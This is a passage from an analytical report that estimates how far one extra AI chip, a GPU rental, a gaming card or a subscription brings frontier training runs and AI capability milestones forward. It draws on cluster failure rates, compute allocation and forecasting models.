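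The difference is large enough to determine whether an extra chip helps at all. The chip does useful work while the run is going, but when it occasionally fails, it stops all the others. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster works 44% of the time and loses the other 56% to failures. The extra chip therefore adds 0.44 of a chip's work, but its failures lose 0.56 of a chip's work across the cluster, so the illustrative run finishes about 70 seconds later. With a failure every 50 minutes, the chip adds 0.8 of a chip's work and its failures lose 0.2. The run then takes 181 days, and the extra chip makes it finish about 117 seconds earlier. These figures are based on the assumptions that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips and that restarts always take 10 minutes.

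No developer would knowingly add a chip that slowed its run. It could leave the chip out, or stop a single failure from halting the whole cluster, as Meta has tried to do. In Meta's new system, when one of the 12 copies of the model fails, the other 11 continue and the repaired copy rejoins later. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%, which is a far larger gain than any likely purchase of extra chips would bring.

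The 80% is less certain than it looks because it comes from one short test at full scale. It assumes that each failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes in total, but in the test the stalls added up to nearly five minutes. The lower figure seems to depend on two fixes that Meta had not yet retested with that many GPUs. With the measured stalls, the share would be about 72%.

Google has stronger evidence because it used a similar method for a complete production run. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports several hardware interruptions an hour on a run spread over multiple data centres. The system dropped the affected group of chips within tens of seconds and continued at about 97% of full speed while that group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. If the illustrative run matched that percentage, an extra chip would save about 124 seconds, almost exactly what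 the simple formula gives.

Larger clusters may bring the problem back. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs in which several groups of chips process the same data, so that a run can continue when one group fails. Its method cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with ordinary duplication, but still needed two to three times the computation. In a run like that, an extra chip would contribute much less than a full chip's work.

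A few spare machines are enough for most failures. For a job on 1,024 machines of 16 GPUs each, Wan and colleagues kept four spare machines ready, which they expected to cover the faulty machines 99% of the time. That is 64 spare GPUs for 16,384 in use. A fifth spare would be needed only in rare cases, such as when a network switch fails, which could take out 32 machines at once.

When a cluster has no spares left, one missing chip can stop a whole copy of the model from training. If a copy needs 1,000 chips and has 999, each day it stands idle delays the illustrative run by about 14 minutes. A single spare that prevented one such day would save as much time as seven ordinary chips added for the whole run. Meta's copies are much larger, and a day without one of the 12 would delay training by about two hours. Developers keep spares for this reason, so an extra chip from outside will seldom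 be the one that gets a copy running again.

### Waiting for the last chip

How a late delivery affects a run depends on how the developer chooses its start date. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips today, expects another 50,000 in 60 days, and wants to do the illustrative run. If it waits for the complete cluster, it finishes 205 days from now. If it starts immediately and adds the other chips when they arrive, it finishes on day 175, a month earlier.

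A developer might instead fix the end date, perhaps because it has planned a product launch, and train as large a model as it can by then. The table compares the three policies, ignoring failures and the size of the model's copies:

| Developer's plan | One more chip from today | One chip of the second delivery arrives ten days late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 100,000 chips | No change, unless it replaces a late chip | Finishes 10 days later |
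| Start with 50,000 and add the rest | Finishes about 151 seconds sooner | Finishes about 9 seconds later |
| Start with 50,000, add the rest and stop on day 175 | Same date, 6 × 10²¹ more operations | Same date, 3.5 × 10²⁰ fewer operations |

A single late chip can delay the whole run only if the developer insists on a complete cluster. An extra chip could then be very valuable as insurance. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the cluster would otherwise be exactly one chip short for ten days, the extra chip would save an expected 86 seconds, not far below the 125 seconds from the formula.

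But a developer has little reason to wait ten days for one more chip in a run of 100,000. Even if a whole 1,000-chip copy were missing for those ten days, starting without it would delay the finish by only about two and a half hours.

Google couldn't use its TPU v3 supercomputers until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables, so one late component delayed the whole machine. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google removed this constraint in the next generation by connecting 64-chip cubes through optical switches, so each cube could start work as soon as it was ready. A late network switch or power connection could still leave thousands of chips idle, and buying another chip wouldn't fix that.

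With a fixed end date, the extra chip does nothing for the date and makes the run about 0.001% larger.

### How developers choose their dates

Economic theory gives a reason to expect a fixed length of run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. By waiting to buy chips, it gets more computing power per dollar, but it has less time left to use it. If the chips' performance per dollar grows at a rate *g* per year, a short wait raises the developer's speed by *g* and cuts the remaining time by 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of years left before the deadline. The two effects balance when

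*L = 1/g*

With *g* at 0.281, their estimate for hardware alone, the best length is about three and a half years. Progress in algorithms gives another reason to wait, which shortens the best length to 1.2 years. A budget that grows every year shortens it further, to six and a half months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, a growing budget gives much less reason to wait, and the best length with all three trends rises to about ten months.

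The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula for *L*. A developer that followed this model would therefore use an extra chip to train a slightly larger model over the same dates, as in the last row of the table.

Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a project begun in 2023, looked at 95 training runs and found that the GPUs they used were two and a half years old on average. If developers had been timing their runs to get better hardware, shorter runs should have used better chips, but in most years there was no such pattern. Many of these runs were tiny by today's standards, but the findings also held for the larger and longer ones.

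In a comment on that work, an Epoch AI researcher said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. On this account, an extra chip would make the model improve slightly faster, so the developer might stop training slightly sooner and still have a slightly better model.

GPT-5 looks more like a training run with a fixed date. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model, and that a larger run would have taken more time or more experiments than OpenAI could manage. OpenAI therefore applied new training methods to a smaller model and released it in August 2025. This is an outside inference, but if it is right, a shortage of computing power made the run smaller rather than later.

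There is also evidence that developers can change the number of chips during a run. Wan and colleagues report that a typical run starts with a small number of copies and then expands to full scale. It may add machines again near the end, when the model learns to handle longer texts. The run starts small so that developers can test new code, but the same software would let them begin before all their chips arrive. Epoch AI also believes that developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run if they put in the engineering work. People on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, but that is hearsay.

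A developer that can drop a copy of the model after a failure and add it back later would have little reason to hold up a run for one missing rack. However, being able to continue with fewer chips, as Meta and Google can, doesn't mean a developer would choose to start with fewer. For a frontier run in 2026, the most plausible effect of an extra chip is some mixture of a slightly earlier finish and a slightly larger run (the last two rows of the table).

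The time saved also depends on the length of the run. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at about nine months, which developers would reach around 2027 if the trend continued, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. An extra chip would shorten a nine-month run on 100,000 chips by almost four minutes. But developers that can no longer lengthen their runs will probably use more chips instead, which would make each chip's contribution smaller.

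### Taking chips from experiments and users

A large developer has many chips outside its biggest training run. A run on 100,000 H100s would have taken up less than 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If a delivery for the run is late, the developer may be able to replace the missing chips with ones it was using for experiments or to serve users.

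The shares that Denain and Wu estimated for final training runs come from companies of very different sizes:

| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's final training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's $5 billion depends on an assumption about how the company spreads research costs over several years in its accounts. The figures also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending because experiments tend to leave chips idle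 more often.

Much of the rest of a developer's computing power goes to serving users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on this in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final training runs were only about 7% of its total compute bill that year.

Suppose 1,000 chips meant for a final training run fail to arrive. The developer could stop its least useful experiments, or slow down its service for free users, and use the freed chips to start the run on time. When the missing chips arrived, the developer could restart the experiments or speed up the service again, but the delivery would not change the date of the run.

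If the developer has already given the run all the chips it wants the run to have, an unexpected extra chip goes to the most useful job the developer had been leaving undone. That job is worth less to the developer than any it was already doing, including the run. Moving chips between jobs therefore protects the run from late deliveries, but it also keeps the run from benefiting much from extra chips. If the extra chip's time were instead divided in OpenAI's average proportions, with half going to research as in 2025 and 9.6% of that half to final training runs as in 2024, it would shorten the illustrative run by about 6 seconds rather than 125, though the true saving could be zero.

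Suppose instead that the run can't start until the developer has done 60 days of experiments on 400,000 chips. One more chip would save about 13 seconds if the experiments can run side by side. If each has to wait for the result of the one before, the chip may save no time. Any experiment the extra chip makes possible is also likely to be one the developer thought it could skip.

OpenAI may have been short of computing power for important experiments in 2025, which Epoch AI thinks is one reason it didn't make GPT-5 larger. OpenAI's research compute spending was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Most of the extra money evidently didn't go to the flagship's final run. The $9 billion was a projection, and a $4 billion change may not be a good guide to how one chip would be used, but the figures are a reason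 not to assume that a new chip would go to the largest run.

The least valuable use of a chip will sometimes be the final training run rather than an experiment. When customers are complaining about slow service and researchers urgently need results, a developer may take chips from the final run. An extra chip bought to serve users could then free another for the run.

All of this depends on being able to move work between chips. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* says that frontier training, high-volume inference and AI agents have different requirements for chips, software, networks and power. A chip in a small data centre near its users may be unable to join a training run hundreds of miles away, even if the developer places little value on its current work. If the training site is short of chips and the developer can't get suitable ones from elsewhere, an extra chip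 there could save close to the full 125 seconds, while the same chip at a site that only serves users would save nothing.

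## From one training run to AI timelines

Finishing a training run a minute earlier brings an AI capability forward by a minute only if nothing else is delaying that capability. Better algorithms can matter more than the size of the run. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model whose final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. The final run for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million, on better chips. Josephson credits DeepSeek's algorithms for the difference.

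A run can also finish early but produce a disappointing model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists good training data among the inputs that could run short and hold back progress. Experiments determine what a developer trains, so a run that starts before their results are available may produce a weaker model.

Then there are competitors. An earlier run changes the date at which anybody first has a capability only if no rival gets there sooner.

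### Why forecasts follow total compute

One way to avoid these complications is to look at all of a developer's compute, including what it uses for experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

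In their model, task length depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute too. Because good ideas get harder to find, steady progress takes more and more experiments. In the long run,

*growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute*

where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the developer always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two grow at the same rate, and

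*growth of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute*

Here γ is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, task length and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. Within the model, that can happen only if γ is constant, so the growth of task length must be proportional to the growth of compute. If one halves, so does the other. (Growth here is the logarithmic rate, so a developer halves it by going from quadrupling its compute each year to doubling it.)

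Whitfill and his co-authors estimate γ at about 0.45, and in an appendix they use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of about 0.89. Task length would then double about every seven months if compute quadrupled every year, which is close to the trend up to 2025, and about every 14 months if compute only doubled every year.

The paper tests whether γ is constant by using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the results fairly well, although task length levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The paper doesn't treat this evidence as decisive.

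The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029, if a 50% success rate is enough. If the required success rate is 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them comes after growth slows.

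If the number of researchers also drives progress and keeps growing as before, halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes much more if γ falls as models get larger, which raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

Some slowdown is likely if the largest developers come to use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that they could then keep quadrupling their compute only if world spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies might cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, leaving progress more dependent on algorithms.

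The dates already look outdated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites newer METR figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. With a multiplier of 0.89, the faster rate would require compute to grow almost ninefold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Either something other than compute sped up progress or the multiplier has risen. Either possibility weakens the claim of strict proportionality.

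### Could software progress break the link?

Whitfill and his co-authors assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. If AI systems can do the research themselves, each improvement in software provides more or better researchers, who improve the software again. Progress could then accelerate without any new chips, a scenario known as a software-only intelligence explosion.

Whether this can happen depends partly on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this as an elasticity of substitution, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above one, more researchers can make up for scarce compute. If it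 is below one, extra researchers eventually run out of experiments to work on.

Two estimates from the same 27 observations gave opposite answers about whether researchers can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when the input was compute, which means researchers can replace it easily. It was about zero when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which means researchers can't replace those experiments at all. A unit of compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, but a frontier-size experiment had become more expensive because the models had grown so much.

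The second version seems closer to how the research works, since a result from a tiny model may not hold for a large one. But it depends more on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Their elasticity estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade.

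Josephson's evidence favours the view that compute limits software progress. He and his colleagues classified past improvements by whether they helped small models. Three that did, tested together on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, improved it as much as using about 3.5 times the compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute, but only at large scale. He suggests that improvements that only help at large scale account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Tom Davidson, who studies software-driven acceleration, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can run the largest ones. Josephson replies that today's "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s. His tests left out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning,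 which may account for much of the recent progress.

Two estimates from autumn 2026 put the feedback from AI to AI research near the point where it would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, to reach that point, a one-point gain on a broad index of AI capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that such a gain has made research 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, though they think the effect is rising. In Tadepalli's model, the feedback sustains itself only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of compute both improve fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about them.

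Chips would still matter if AI software began rapidly improving itself, because the automated researchers would run on them. Suppose this happened at OpenAI while its compute stayed at 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a year. If research sped up in proportion to compute, one more chip would save about 19 seconds over that year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, which would reduce the saving to about 9 seconds.

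*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a condition under which small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. If software alone drives progress, this compounding doesn't increase the time gained from one extra chip. A developer that is 19 seconds ahead stays 19 seconds ahead, although its lead in capability grows as progress speeds up.

### One chip on a growing curve

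The delay from 2029 to 2033 comes from a lower growth rate, so dividing it by a number of chips wouldn't give the effect of one chip. A change in the growth rate shifts distant milestones more than near ones. If the logarithm of compute grew 1% faster, a level due in five years would arrive 18 days early and one due in ten years 36 days early. If a one-time addition instead kept compute 1% above its old path, every later level would arrive 2.6 days early.

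To see where the 2.6 days come from, suppose compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and a developer permanently raises it by a fraction *x*. It now has the compute it would otherwise have reached after a time *t*, where *gᵗ* = 1 + *x*. For a small addition,

*advance in years = x / ln(g)*

In the compute-slowdown model, capability is eventually brought forward by the same amount. The multiplier of 0.89 cancels out because it scales both the gain from the addition and the normal rate of progress. About half of the gain comes directly from training, and the rest comes later, as extra experiments improve the algorithms.

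The table applies the formula to one H100-equivalent:

| Total compute | Yearly growth | Advance from one chip | Chips needed for a one-day advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1.7 million | 4× | 13 seconds | 6,500 |
| OpenAI, if growth slows | 2× | 27 seconds | 3,200 |
| OpenAI, counting better algorithms | 10× | 8 seconds | 10,700 |
| World, 20 million | 4× | 1.1 seconds | 76,000 |
| World, slower forecast | 2.25× | 1.9 seconds | 44,000 |

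An extra chip saves more time when growth is slow, because the developer would otherwise have waited longer for the same increase. The tenfold figure is an estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) for the combined growth of hardware and algorithms. It fits the case where algorithms would improve at the same pace with or without the extra chip. The 2.25-fold figure comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Epoch AI's later estimate that world compute tripled in 2025 would put the time saved at 1.4 seconds.

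These figures are near the upper end for a single purchase because they assume that the chip adds to the total, has power and does as much useful work as the developer's other chips.

The formula also holds only if the addition stays a constant fraction of the total. One extra chip becomes a smaller fraction as the rest of the fleet grows. After a year at fourfold growth, OpenAI would have 6.8 million H100-equivalents, and the lead from one extra chip would have shrunk from 13 seconds to about 3. To stay 13 seconds ahead, OpenAI would need four extra chips by then and 16 a year later.

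Eventually the chip also wears out or becomes too inefficient to run. If compute grows fourfold a year and the chip is retired after five years, retirement hardly matters, because the chip's advance has already fallen to about a hundredth of a second. If compute grows by only 30% a year, the chip still provides over a quarter of its original advance after five years, and retirement removes that remaining advance.

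If the chip's work leads to a better algorithm, that knowledge remains after the chip is gone. But at the end of the chip's first year, OpenAI's fleet could do that year of computing in 4.6 seconds. After five years, the fleet could do all the chip's work in a tenth of a second.

### The rack, the rental and the gaming card

For a particular run, the four factors from the start of the report can be multiplied directly. Take the 145-day run on 100,000 chips, where one more chip saves 125 seconds, and suppose the leading developer will do the first run of that size. The table shows how a rack of 72 similar chips could change its date:

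| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in the leader's chips | −9 | +36 | +72 | Low: a rival buys the rack, and 13% of its chips would have gone to the leader. Central: the leader buys it, with an even chance of cutting a later order. High: it cuts nothing |
| Fraction powered | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | The central value is a guess |
| Fraction given to the run | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | Central: half of compute goes to research, and about a tenth of that to final runs, as at OpenAI |
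| Time saved per chip | 125 seconds | 63 seconds | 125 seconds | Central: half the benefit goes into a larger run |
| Change in the run's date | 19 minutes later | 1.7 minutes earlier | 2.5 hours earlier | |

In the low case, the 13% comes from the earlier example with guessed elasticities, and the leader bears the whole loss. If the leader took those chips from its experiments instead, the delay could be close to zero.

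The fraction given to the run affects the size of the result most. With the other central values unchanged, increasing it from zero to one raises the result from zero to 34 minutes. Doubling the time saved per chip, or having the leader keep all 72 chips, adds less than two minutes. Dean forecasts that training runs will use about 20% of the leading company's compute in 2027, which would raise the central result to nearly seven minutes. The net change in chips also matters because it is the only factor that can be negative.

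The 5% is an average. If the run gets one new rack in twenty and none of the others, the central result poorly predicts the effect of any single rack.

The other two purchases have much smaller effects:

| Purchase | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 36 seconds later | 0.1 seconds later | 5 seconds earlier |
| One gaming card | 7 seconds later | A few thousandths of a second later | No change |

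In the low case for the rental, all thousand hours come from the run, which is unlikely because few rented machines could join it. In the central case, 14% of the hours would have gone to frontier developers, and the run loses 5% of those. Half of the run's loss delays it, and half makes the model smaller. In the high case, the rented machine would have been idle, so nobody loses any time. The rental also prompts the provider to add about 1,100 GPU-hours of capacity early. Frontier developers get 13% of those hours, and the leader uses them all for its run.

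Buying the gaming card affects AI training only through the memory the card uses. Assuming the card has 16 GB, it has an eighteenth of the memory in a B300. In the low case, this counts as an eighteenth of a chip missing from the run, although the two products use different kinds of memory. The central case assumes a 10% chance that the memory would otherwise have gone into an accelerator, then applies the same fractions as for the rental. If the shop never replaces the card, the effect is zero.

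All three ranges include zero, and two of the three central values are negative. So the direction of the effect depends on who buys the chip. A frontier developer's order will probably help its own run, while an outsider's purchase in a shortage is more likely to delay frontier training slightly.

The effects of larger orders are easier to estimate. An order worth *k* steps crosses *k* thresholds, give or take one, so the error from using an average is at most about 1/*k*. If each copy of a model needs 1,000 chips, an order of 10,000 for the run adds about ten copies, and the average is accurate to roughly 10%. In the example of a manufacturer that adds capacity in blocks of 100,000 chips, the same accuracy would require an order of about a million. AWS's plan for 2 million GPUs is large enough, but it could also change prices and other companies' plans, which an average based on small changes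 would miss.

### What a subscription pays for

Most people who pay for AI buy a subscription rather than chips. Their money can still lead to more chips, because higher revenue lets an AI company spend more on computing. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop from capability to revenue to compute in their broader model.

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money, have tried to put a dollar figure on the harm of a subscription by asking what donation would offset it. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* sets out a plan to give $480 to two organisations working on AI risk, matching two years of subscription fees.

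A later published model estimates the cost of offsetting the harm from an extra dollar of an AI company's revenue. It assumes that the dollar raises the company's valuation by about $7, the typical ratio for a start-up in 2025, and that the company then raises new capital worth 5 to 20% of its valuation and spends it. The model divides this extra spending by the $66 billion that frontier companies are projected to spend in 2026, then multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting all the harm those companies do, estimated at 10 to 100 times current spending on AI safety.

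The mean estimate is 87 cents of donations per dollar of subscription, but the median is 6 cents. The mean is higher because of a small chance of very large harm. The cost of offsetting all AI companies' harm is the weakest input, since nobody knows whether any amount of money would be enough. The $66 billion figure also looks too low, given that OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the true total were twice as large, the required donation would halve.

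In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, one commenter suggests that $10 a year would more than offset a $20 monthly subscription. That is about 4 cents per dollar, close to the model's median. The commenter treats a subscription as if the company had found a $20 bill, with no effect on its valuation. But a commenter in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* guesses that subscriptions matter mostly as evidence of growth. If so, the $7 multiplier could be too low.

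*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* also describes an objection to offsetting itself, but doesn't find it decisive. The objection is that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should give to whichever cause does the most good, whether or not it is related to the harm they caused.

The main problem with using the model for a forecast is that it links revenue to spending but leaves out the buffers between spending and training. Investors may agree to the same valuation with or without one more subscriber. During a chip shortage, the extra money may raise prices or buy chips that a rival would have bought. The company may also spend it on salaries or advertising, or buy chips that it can't yet power.

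Even without those buffers, the effect on dates is tiny. If each dollar of revenue adds $7 to the valuation and the company raises a tenth of that increase, a $240 yearly subscription leads to $168 of extra spending. Dean forecast a cost of about $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, so the money would pay for less than a hundredth of one. If each chip brings dates forward by 13 seconds, the subscription would bring them forward by about a tenth of a second.

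The subscriber also uses chips, since every answer takes computing time. If the company is short of chips and diverts some from its researchers to serve a heavy user, the subscription could delay its research before the extra revenue has paid for anything.
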